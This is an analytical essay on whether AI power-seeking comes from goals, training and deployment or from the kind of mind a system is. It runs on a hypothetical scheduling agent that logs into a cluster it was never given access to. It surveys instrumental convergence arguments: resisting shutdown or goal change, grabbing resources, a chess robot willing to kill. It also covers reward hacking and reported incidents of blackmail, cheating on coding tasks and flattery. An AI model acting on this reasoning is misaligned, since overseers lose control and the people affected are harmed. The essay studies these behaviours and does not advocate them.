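# Whether power-seeking by AI systems depends on their goals and deployment or on their cognitive kind

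## What the question is, and the terms it turns on

In AI safety research, power-seeking means an AI system gaining or keeping resources, access or influence that the people responsible for it did not intend it to have. The worry is at least twenty years old and probably much older. The most serious version concerns systems far more capable than people, which might gain enough power to take decisions about the future away from humans. Researchers disagree about what would cause power-seeking. Some hold that capable non-human minds will seek power because of the kind of minds they are, and will end up working against people. Others attribute it to particular goals, training methods and conditions of use, and think systems need not seek power where these differ.

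An example shows how much the explanations differ. Suppose a laboratory uses an AI agent to schedule its computing jobs. The agent is allowed to use one cluster of machines, and the researchers want several hundred simulations finished by Friday. In a configuration file, the agent comes across a working password for a second cluster, which belongs to another group and is idle at night. Nobody gave the agent access to that cluster, but using it would finish the work on Wednesday, and the agent logs in.

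On one account, competence fully explains this. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, very roughly, as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Extra machines help with simulating proteins, weather or anything else, so any good planner in the same position would log in.

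Someone who thinks the agent has alien motives would explain its behavior differently. Training rewards some results, and a system may come to want something that happened to accompany the reward, such as short queues or open connections. The agent would then care little whether the simulations were useful to anyone, and the Friday deadline would only give it an opportunity to pursue what it wanted.

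The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes emphasises the methods used to build AI systems. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding the results of its actions) and planning algorithms exist to find actions that maximise an objective by any means available, and that they turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". A scheduler that earned reward for finished jobs, and lost none for borrowing passwords, would learn to borrow passwords. It would pursue the goal its trainers rewarded, but without scruple, whereas the agent with alien motives would pursue a different goal.

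A more ordinary explanation is imitation. People under deadline do borrow a colleague's login, and language models learn from what people write. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that an AI assistant behaves much like a character built from the people and fictional figures in its training text. If they are right, dangerous behaviour would come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

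Or the cause may lie mostly outside the agent. The password was in a readable file, the instructions included a deadline but no limits, and nobody was monitoring the second cluster.

These accounts can be true together, but they lead to different predictions. If skill at planning is enough to make the agent seek more machines, giving it a different job should make little difference. If it sought them because it could read the file, moving the file should stop it. If it sought them because of how it was rewarded in training, an equally skilled agent with a different training history might have finished on Friday with the machines it had.

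### Power, goals and setting

Power, in this debate, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether through resources, access, influence or open options. Tarsney uses the term to cover most of the things that theorists expect agents to find useful, such as staying in operation, resources, information and better cognitive abilities. Such a broad definition causes problems. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) counts as power-seeking any action that widens what an agent can achieve by preserving options, acquiring resources or keeping control of its surroundings. By that standard, a scheduler seeks power when it saves a backup, or when it asks the laboratory for a second cluster and the laboratory approves.

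The safety worry is about power-seeking in a narrower sense, which is acting to gain or keep power beyond what the task and the people in charge allow. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gave the worry its standard form as an argument in six premises. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith reserves the word "rogue" for attempts to gain and maintain power in ways that are both problematic and unintended. The scheduler that asks first gains power but does not seek it in this narrower sense, while the one that logs in unasked does, though on a very small scale. An argument that AI systems will seek power in the broad sense therefore does not show that they will seek it in the narrower one.

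A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps with something else. ("Want" here means what the agent's choices steer towards, whether or not it has experiences.) If the scheduler's final goal is finished simulations, the second cluster is an instrumental goal, and the scheduler should stop wanting it when the queue is empty. If training has left it wanting access for its own sake, it will still want the cluster then. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes both possibilities as parts of the usual argument. A model that trains on very many tasks in which power helps might develop an inherent tendency to seek it, or might only learn to reason, on each task, that power would help.

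Deployment conditions are the task, instructions, access, oversight, competition and legal setting in which a system acts. They can affect whether an agent seeks power even if its goals stay fixed. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code. Hacking into a large amount of extra computing capacity might help in principle, but the AI wouldn't have time to gain access and then use the capacity. A five-day deadline would remove that obstacle.

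### How developers make an AI agent

Two of the explanations for the scheduler's conduct, reward and imitation, refer to stages of its training. Developers start with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of data, much of it human writing. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any document. Marks and colleagues point out that, to do this well, it has to model the beliefs and intentions of the people who write the documents and appear in them.

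Further training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on chosen examples in a given domain and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers verified to be correct. They then add software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model drafts a plan, and the software carries out the steps and returns the results so that the model can revise the plan. The scheduling agent is therefore shaped both by imitating people and by reward, and it works in a setting that somebody else arranged.

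### Three senses of "cognitive kind"

The meaning of "non-human minds inevitably seek power" depends on what makes a mind count as non-human, and writers on the subject use at least three criteria.

The kind may be capable consequentialist planners, systems that choose actions by searching for those that best bring about a wanted future state. On this reading the word "non-human" adds nothing to the claim, because a person of equal skill and single-mindedness would behave in the same way, and the claim does not cover non-human systems that do not plan. It is also not entirely clear which systems belong to the kind. Tarsney observes that language models are not particularly agentic on their own and become so inside larger systems that turn their plans into action. Carlsmith adds that a model may be capable of planning while something other than planning drives its output. The same model could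 therefore count as a planner in one product and not in another, in which case membership in this kind depends a good deal on deployment.

Cognitive kind may instead mean origin. The claim then covers every mind that did not come from human descent and upbringing, whatever it does and however it works. This is the boldest reading and the hardest to support, because the minds it covers have so little in common. Byrnes, among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, refuses to reason about a randomly chosen mind, since minds do not appear out of nowhere. The term AI covers A* search (a method for finding routes), MuZero (a program that learned to play games) and language models, and Byrnes thinks such algorithms differ from one another much more than people do. A mind of non-human origin may also still have a human-like character. Marks and colleagues describe three common pictures of an AI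 assistant, as a rigid program, an alien creature and something like a digital human, and find the last the most useful for predicting what assistants do. They leave open whether the underlying model has some agency of its own behind the character.

The kind may also be defined by how a system is built. The claim then covers only systems built in a certain way, and may not apply to other non-human minds. Byrnes defends a strong version, in which planners that learn by reinforcement will be ruthless by default, while systems that learn by imitating people will not be, because the people they imitate are not. This distinction doesn't separate humans from machines either. Byrnes thinks human brains also work by reinforcement learning and planning, but that evolution added social instincts that keep most people from being ruthless. This version is also more conditional than "inevitably" suggests,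 since Byrnes expects ruthless systems unless someone invents a technique that prevents them.

### How strong a claim "inevitable" needs

Much of the debate draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that the same instrumental goals are useful for very different final goals. In 2012, Bostrom went in one sentence from what would help an agent to what many agents are likely to do. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe requires. Applied to power, the three claims are as follows.

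- The usefulness claim: power would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
- The pursuit claim: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- The catastrophic pursuit claim: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

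An agent that has several goals, and will not sacrifice all the rest to one, may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents also pursue things to different degrees. Most people seek some money, and Thorstad hopes for a monthly salary. Far fewer would seek a fortune by seriously harming others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

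The analogy proves that the claims are separate, but not that AI agents have anything that plays the part of Thorstad's respect for the law, which is the fact in dispute. On the logical point, though, critic and proponent are now close to agreeing. Carlsmith now writes that finding some incentive towards power in part of an AI's motives is not enough, and admits having left the idea too vague in earlier work. The incentive must also prevail over everything else the system cares about and over its other options.

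In the laboratory, the usefulness claim held before the agent did anything, because more machines meant faster results. Tarsney quotes an earlier remark of Carlsmith's that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". If so, the usefulness claim is easy to establish, and the argument depends on the later steps. The unauthorised login is one instance supporting the pursuit claim. It is little evidence for the catastrophic claim, because an agent that borrows an idle cluster to meet a deadline may have no use for anything more once the jobs are done.

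Even the catastrophic pursuit claim is only about what is likely for a wide range of agents. To say that AI will *inevitably* seek power, one must change "likely" to "certain" and "a wide range" to "all" in the pursuit claim. To say that AI will inevitably disempower humanity, one must make the same changes to the catastrophic claim and also show that the attempts would succeed, which the words "if they succeeded" leave open. The best-known arguments are for much weaker claims. Carlsmith's premise, as Thorstad reports it, is that *some* misaligned systems (those whose goals are not the ones people wanted) will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.

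Amodei, whose company sells AI systems and so has a stake in the matter, attributes the claim that power-seeking is inevitable to a group of pessimists. He rejects it, saying they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He also rejects the opposite view, that a model trained to follow instructions could no more go rogue than a robot vacuum cleaner could. AI systems have engaged in deception, blackmail and cheating that their makers did not want. This is good evidence that such a model could go rogue, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

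### Seeking power and being opposed

An AI system can seek power without being an opponent of people. Opposition means that AI systems and people each gain from the other's loss, with or without hostility. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports several reasons to expect advanced AI to pursue power and autonomy, but calls it uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones.

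An agent could seek power without opposing anyone. Thorstad notes that an agent might put itself in the best possible position to achieve its goals out of a selfless desire to benefit humanity. The scheduler comes close to this example if it has only the researchers' goals and the second cluster would otherwise have stood idle. It has still overstepped, and the laboratory has lost some control over who uses its machines, which is a real harm even if the results please everyone. But the scheduler gains nothing from that loss of control, and permission to use the cluster would have served it equally well.

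Amodei gives some strange examples of opposition without power-seeking. An AI might conclude that it is inside a video game whose object is to defeat all the other players, or it might take moral ideas to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves extermination for its treatment of animals. Amodei says such states are not exactly power-seeking, though they could produce coherent and destructive behaviour. In a milder case, the laboratory's scheduler might come to regard the biologists' animal research as wrong and put their simulations at the back of the queue every night. By its own standards, it would gain whenever they failed, but an audit for unauthorised access would find nothing because it would be acting within the permissions it already has.

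## The view that any capable planner will seek power

The explanation for the scheduler's login that assumes least about the agent is that it was good at planning. The general argument predates today's AI agents. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro listed several "drives" to expect in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, with a transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that unless its designers were very careful, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

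The reasoning comes from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one journey after another and never be better off. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that avoids every loss of this sort must act as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability:

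EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Competition and natural selection penalize only the irrationalities that happen to be exposed. A system that can rewrite itself could look for all of them, so Omohundro expected self-improving systems to come close to perfect consistency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less sure, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to remove them. The rest of the argument requires only that an agent compare futures by how well they serve its goal, which it can do without being perfectly consistent.

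Suppose the chess robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running, and estimates a 1 per cent chance that its owner will unplug it next week. That risk lowers its expected total by 100 wins, so any precaution that sacrifices fewer than 100 wins is worth taking. The robot can reach this result without fearing death, and it ignores the owner's welfare because its utility function counts only wins. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, concludes that the robot would be willing to kill if its owner kept trying to unplug it.

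### Four goals that serve almost any other

Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file. Survival, goal preservation, self-improvement and resources are supposed to be useful to AI systems in the same way.

An agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own survival, because surviving lets it keep working towards that goal. An agent whose task ends today has much less reason to resist being shut down tonight. A program that can copy itself might accept the loss of one copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

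Bostrom therefore regards goal preservation as in a sense more basic than survival. If someone tried to make the chess robot care about checkers as well, it would expect to play less chess, so by its present goal it should resist. But an agent sometimes has reason to change its goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. It might also delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter. People also change their goals knowingly, for example when they decide to have a child and expect to come to value the child for its own sake.

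The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. This may well be right, but it is less reassuring about a planner that ranks futures by its present goal. Such a planner still has the goal when it decides, and will usually prefer the future in which it keeps the goal.

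An agent has reason to improve itself because a better algorithm takes effort to develop once and helps from then on. Omohundro thought that almost any system would look for such improvements and would treat barriers as problems to solve. If its designers denied it access to its own code, for example, it might build a second program to do the improved computation. Bostrom is more cautious here too, because thinking takes time and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after it has attached itself permanently to a rock and has less need to think. Bostrom does expect a very strong interest in self-improvement in one special case, where an agent with fairly unbounded goals is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

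Resources are the most intuitive of the four, since nearly everything an agent might do takes matter, energy or computing power. The chess robot could use more processors, and money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in its goal counts against robbing a bank to get them. Even modest goals may have no natural stopping point. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then keep spending resources on recounting them, because each count slightly raises the probability that there are 32. An agent that also dislikes effort might still start a copy of itself without that dislike, since doing so takes little effort.

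Bostrom says the paperclip example only works if the agent can do the extra counting without giving up anything it cares about. He also says that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources, or with rivals as powerful as themselves, may often find that expansion isn't worthwhile. In the classic argument, the agent that seeks unlimited resources is a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious competitors. So how much a planner tries to acquire depends partly on its circumstances, even in the version of the argument that people usually cite for the opposite view.

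### Why the argument is about planning

Bostrom's paper also contains the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A superintelligence might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi. There are minor exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

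One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and do it. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at planning but lack whatever ability it takes to fully understand moral facts, even if such facts exist and motivate anyone who does fully understand them.

The thesis implies that we can't rely on intelligence to bring good goals with it, but it doesn't predict which goals AI systems will have. It concerns what is logically possible, and a benevolent superintelligence is possible too. Bostrom separately adds that a superintelligence that cares only about pi would probably be technically easier to build than a benevolent one. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, but developers now start by pretraining on human writing, which makes it hard to argue that a mind devoted to pi would be easier to build.

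Together, the two theses make this an argument about planners of any origin, including people. Omohundro compares the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, argued in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) that there is no reason to expect a human-like lust for power in artificial agents, because they would not share human evolutionary history. It added that they would still have incentives to acquire resources, because more resources help with nearly all goals, and that they would not automatically acquire a human sense of fairness or compassion. On this view, the motive for seeking power comes from planning, and non-human origin matters because the agent may lack the scruples that restrain most people.

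### From useful to pursued, and from pursued to catastrophic

The whole argument can be written as six premises, of which the last two carry most of the dispute.

1. Developers will build capable consequentialist planners.
2. Such a planner could have almost any final goal, however capable it is.
3. Power raises the chances of achieving almost any final goal (the usefulness claim).
4. A sufficiently capable planner will notice this.
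5. Nothing else the planner cares about, and no cost or risk in its situation, will usually outweigh the gain. Most capable planners will therefore pursue power (the step from "useful" to "pursued").
6. Most of them will go on gaining from more power until people have lost control of the future, and will not care enough about people to stop before then (the step from "pursued" to "pursued at humanity's expense").

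In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects to the third premise. Saying that power helps with a goal requires an account of what promoting a goal means, and Sharadin argues that the leading philosophical accounts undermine the frightening conclusions. This is a problem for a thesis about all possible goals, but it matters less for the goals that people actually give to AI agents. We don't need a theory of promotion to see that a second cluster would speed up the simulations.

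The best defence of the fifth premise is in MIRI's *The Problem*. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Large projects go wrong in ways that nobody foresees, and only a system that keeps finding ways round obstacles will finish them. If an opponent blocks one of its plans, Stockfish, the top chess program, finds another, and appealing to fairness won't make it play less hard. For an AI system working in the world, a person who wants to switch it off or change its goals is also an obstacle. Developers can't simply remove this persistence, because the system's usefulness depends on it.

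The chess program Stockfish never tries to unplug its opponent's computer, because it searches only over chess moves. Rob Bensinger, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), similarly observes that the Go program AlphaGo considers sequences of board positions, not states of the physical universe. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, objects that in Omohundro's argument the goal always justifies the means, even when the goal is only to win at chess. An agent with a browser and a command line can search a much wider range of actions, so it lacks the protection of a narrow search. Still, persistence towards a goal and willingness to use any means are different properties, and a planner could have a great deal of one without the other.

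Omohundro did not think the result was inevitable. He expected the drives to do harm unless designers included prosocial terms in the utility function, and he also recommended laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths. The question is therefore how likely the fifth premise is to hold. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner complains that leading AI researchers who debated the subject in 2019 never addressed how likely power-seeking is to be optimal, or to be learned, in a given environment.

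The sixth premise requires a planner that will take power from people on any scale. Stuart Russell, author of the most widely used AI textbook, gave an example that Thorstad quotes. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials. In Bostrom's example, an agent cooperates with people for as long as this produces more digits of pi. Once it expects to produce more digits by destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Neither system hates anyone, and *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice.

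Thorstad asks how far a system's values would have to differ from human ones for this to happen. The system might care much too little about people losing control, or it might care about that to a reasonable degree but value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but would meet neither condition. Thorstad also gave Russell's case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, asking it to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It replied that it would not infect anyone, because the point was to save lives.

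A chat reply is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the laboratories. MIRI answers that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes, and Thorstad's trial does not rule this out. But the trial does count against one assumption in Russell's story, that a machine able to absorb the whole biomedical literature would take the literal words of a request as its only goal. Without this assumption, defending the sixth premise requires another reason to expect such extreme indifference.

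### Whether the danger lies in the plans themselves

Some writers think the argument needs no claims about what an AI system cares about. Zack M. Davis, who writes on AI safety, has said that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about AI psychology. Bensinger expands on this by imagining all the possible plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious task, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer). If one of these plans were picked at random, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, Bensinger thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

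Bensinger writes that the danger is "in the task itself". He argues that a sufficiently hard project usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and eliminating threats. Humans are a resource, and they are also a threat because they could build a rival system.

Bensinger's argument also depends on the premise that current machine learning is on track to produce systems whose plans are more like randomly chosen ones than like those of a civilisation of human geniuses. He concedes in a note that neither is a particularly good approximation. He also accepts that some internal machinery could limit a system to a much safer range of plans that are still powerful enough to be useful, though he doubts that anyone knows how to build it.

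Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from and worked on the best-known theorems about it, replied in January 2026. He distinguishes two kinds of convergence. Instrumental convergence means that most goals give an AI system reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power. Success-conditioned convergence, his name for what Bensinger describes, means that most of the plans that achieve one hard goal are dangerous. Turner argues that both depend on how a system selects its actions, which is what he means by psychology. Picking at random with a preference for short plans is itself a method of selection. An AI averse to lying would choose a different plan from an AI that hated people, even if both chose from the same list.

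On Turner's account, the task and the environment determine how much a system lowers its chance of success by keeping to safe plans. Suppose that the best plan of any kind has a 90 per cent chance of success and the best safe plan has a 70 per cent chance. Turner calls this 20-point gap the alignment tax, and a better character would not make it smaller. Whether the system accepts the lower chance depends on its psychology. If no safe plan exists, any attempt at the task is dangerous whatever the system's psychology, but if a safe plan is as likely to succeed as any other, the danger comes entirely from that psychology.

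If success meant finishing by Friday, the scheduler could succeed within the limits on its access, because its own cluster would have been enough. If the researchers had wanted the results by Wednesday, the permitted plan would have failed, and the agent would have had to choose between meeting the deadline and respecting those limits. A change of deadline can therefore make safety conflict more with the task without changing the agent.

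One commenter on Turner's reply thought that it proved too little. In the commenter's example, two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door. Anyone who tries to shut the door with more than 55 per cent of the particles on the left will fail, and the natural explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. This explanation still holds even though a device could, in principle, track the particles and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction. Similarly, "most successful plans kill people" might be a good first explanation of why a real AI project ended in disaster, even though a different AI could have chosen another plan. The commenter claimed only that Turner had not ruled out this comparison, not that AI is in fact like the gas.

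The comparison is fair, but it works for gas because an ordinary door doesn't respond to where the particles are, whereas AI developers respond to what their systems produce. They train the systems on human writing and reward some behaviours over others, which changes the plans the systems are likely to come up with. In the comments under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, readers disputed how random the result is. Training favours simple networks, and one reader noted that Bensinger's preference for short plans seemed to reflect this. Another replied that a plan being short is very different from the world model that generates it being simple, and that the simplicity of the world model matters more for whether a system thinks like a person.

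Davis's claim fails because a list of plans does nothing until something chooses from it. Bensinger's argument still holds as a point about how reliable an AI system's restraint would need to be. Suppose only one in a thousand of the plans that would achieve a very hard task is safe, and a system draws plans at random from the list and rejects those it recognises as dangerous. If it misses one dangerous plan in a hundred, it will accept about ten dangerous plans for every safe one. On an easier task, where half the plans are safe, the same system would accept one dangerous plan for every hundred safe ones.

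These numbers are only illustrative. Bensinger gives no figure beyond "the vast majority", and a system that tended to think of decent plans first would not draw from the whole list. Turner does not rule out a weaker conjecture, that optimising hard for success will by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. Unlike the claim about plans alone, this is a prediction about how such training affects a system, and researchers can test it by training systems in different ways.

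## The view that trained minds will want alien things and so work against people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that because developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, a system ends up with whatever drives happened to earn reward in training. They predict that those drives will match what the developers wanted only while the system has few options. A superintelligence pursuing them would have no use for people and would use up the things people need to live, causing human extinction as a side effect. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

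The argument about capable planners applies to almost any final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on it, but they add a claim about which goals trained systems will have. This added claim would turn power-seeking into opposition to people.

Suppose training has made the laboratory's scheduler want short queues. While it can only assign jobs to machines, it will run them promptly and seem helpful. With an administrator's password, it could also shorten the queue by deleting jobs, and with enough power over the laboratory, it could stop anyone from ever submitting another.

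### Squirrels, and the drives that training leaves behind

AI developers write readable code, but that code only trains the network. It runs gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the numbers in the network little by little to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page of the book's online supplement, that experts know a great deal about this process but very little about how the resulting network works inside.

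Their main illustration is the squirrel, which hoards nuts because it wants to hoard nuts. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, it plausibly doesn't know that hoarding will give it food later, let alone that this helps it pass on its genes. A squirrel could in principle hoard as part of a plan to have descendants, but that would take a brain with concepts like winter, eating and mating, and squirrels had to survive the winter long before they could have had one. The instinct evolved first because it was much easier for natural selection to find. It isn't a very good instinct, since a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide.

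Gradient descent also tends to keep whatever most easily improves the score. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and Yudkowsky and Soares think some models ended up with something like an impulse to flatter, which persisted even when a user was at risk of psychosis. Training data also doesn't clearly separate helping people from getting them to say it helped, so a system that plans towards a goal could learn either goal and earn the same reward.

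Thorstad describes several similar mistakes that researchers have seen in much simpler systems. An agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The tomato agent's reward was badly chosen, but the second agent was rewarded for opening chests, which is what its trainers wanted, so choosing a good reward is not enough.

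Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison with evolution. They aren't neutral, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and write that their critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, which makes it more like the learning inside a brain. Such learning can shape values, as when a person who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest very probably comes to think so too.

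This is a real difference, and MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. But control over every parameter helps training correct only the behaviour it measures, and training can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same behaviour. The person in the example also has a brain that readily adopts the norms of people nearby, and the dispute is over whether a neural network does anything similar.

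Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) raises an objection to the squirrel story that seems better to me.

Natural selection could not have aimed the motives of squirrels or humans at genetic fitness, because squirrels never had the concept and humans acquired it only recently. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human text very early, so later training can build on those concepts, although, as Carlsmith says, a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

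### What happens when the options widen

Human taste buds illustrate the next step. Our ancestors had to eat before they understood nutrition, and genes could link pleasure to sweetness far more easily than to the idea of a healthy diet. Sweetness was a useful guide to nutrition at the time. People still desire it, but they have since learned to make food that excites the taste buds more than anything in nature, and much of it is bad for them.

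In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that practically every choice would be an extreme case for a superintelligence, because it would have options that no human or AI has had before. If they are right, good behaviour under ordinary conditions offers little reassurance about how a superintelligence would behave.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this reasoning would also apply to our own descendants, who will differ from us because of selection and training, much of it cultural. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) argues that if nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, we should expect any large and powerful group of changed descendants to kill the rest. This suggests that the argument proves too much. Some people have answered that AI will change faster. Hanson replies that culture also changes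 fast and makes human desires quite pliable.

A reader of Hanson's post compared values to an engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but someone who understands engines can change the design without ruining it. On this view, good things last because beings who care about them deliberately make others who care about them. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, that they are simply on the side of humans against AIs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sees a significant chance that superintelligence would cause extinction, but suggests in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) that it might instead be a worthy descendant of humanity.

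Parents don't understand their children's brains the way an engineer understands an engine, yet people have passed on love and a sense of fairness for thousands of years. This weakens the engine comparison, because it shows that ignorance of how a mind works can't be enough to make its values unpredictable. Perhaps human values survive because children inherit nearly the same kind of brain as their parents. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid Hanson's conclusion, but only by relying on specific differences between brains and neural networks rather than on general facts about training.

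Unpredictable drives would also matter less if developers could correct them along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a gap between when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and when it would succeed if it tried, and they argue that safety methods developed before the gap must work on the first attempt after it. Barnett and colleagues expect a continuum, including a stage when AI systems, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that stage, people could observe problems and fix them. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

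Gradual progress helps only if the problems appear early, and MIRI thinks many of them won't. Giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, won't tell you whether they would abuse real power. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase a system's abilities only where it has no opportunity to seize power, then train and test it at that level before giving it more access. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work, so that it can't tell which tasks they will check. Both measures reduce how far a system's good behaviour has to carry over into unfamiliar conditions, though neither removes the risk.

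### Whether today's behaviour counts as evidence

Barnett and colleagues' strongest complaint is that the theory of alien drives makes no testable prediction about existing systems. The closest they find to evidence is a list of incidents in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the book's supplement. It includes blackmail by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts from xAI's Grok, and chatbots that flattered users or fed their delusions. They answer that all of this behaviour is recognisably human. They also compare suspicion of friendly AI systems to suspicion of a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. The coworker might be plotting to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without evidence.

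Other examples in the supplement are harder to call human. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box while trying to protect them. GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other language models judged delightful. The prose is perhaps the more telling example because, like junk food, it satisfies a taste that is no longer a guide to quality, but it has nothing to do with power.

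The charge that the theory is untestable is also in tension with another part of the same essay. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory most naturally predicts AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If that counts as evidence against the theory, the theory is testable. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a system with alien drives acts helpfully under ordinary conditions, so everyday helpfulness can't settle whether the theory is right. One reader of the essay similarly argued that people can have good reasons to expect a behaviour that won't appear until systems are more capable.

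These replies are reasonable, but they make it harder to use today's failures as evidence. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that alignment is hard, without treating good behaviour there as a sign that it is easy. Both kinds of behaviour should count as evidence. MIRI's *The Problem* argues for pessimism on different grounds. It says most possible goals would be very bad for people, so not knowing a superintelligence's goals is no reason for optimism. But counting possible goals, like counting possible plans, tells us little about which ones training will produce.

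As of November 2025, Carlsmith had seen no especially worrying case of an AI system going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal. Systems that deceived people or resisted shutdown were mostly trying to be helpful or harmless, to finish a task, or to act out a recognisable character. Some may have come to want power or survival for its own sake. This is much stronger evidence that trained systems sometimes seek power than that alien drives are the reason.

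### How wrong a goal would have to be

Thorstad reconstructs the argument from misalignment with two premises: that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The word "misaligned" has to mean the same thing in both. In the weak sense of the green-tea example, the first premise is very plausible but the second isn't. If the sense is strong enough to make the second premise plausible, the first needs a separate defence, and Thorstad doesn't find one.

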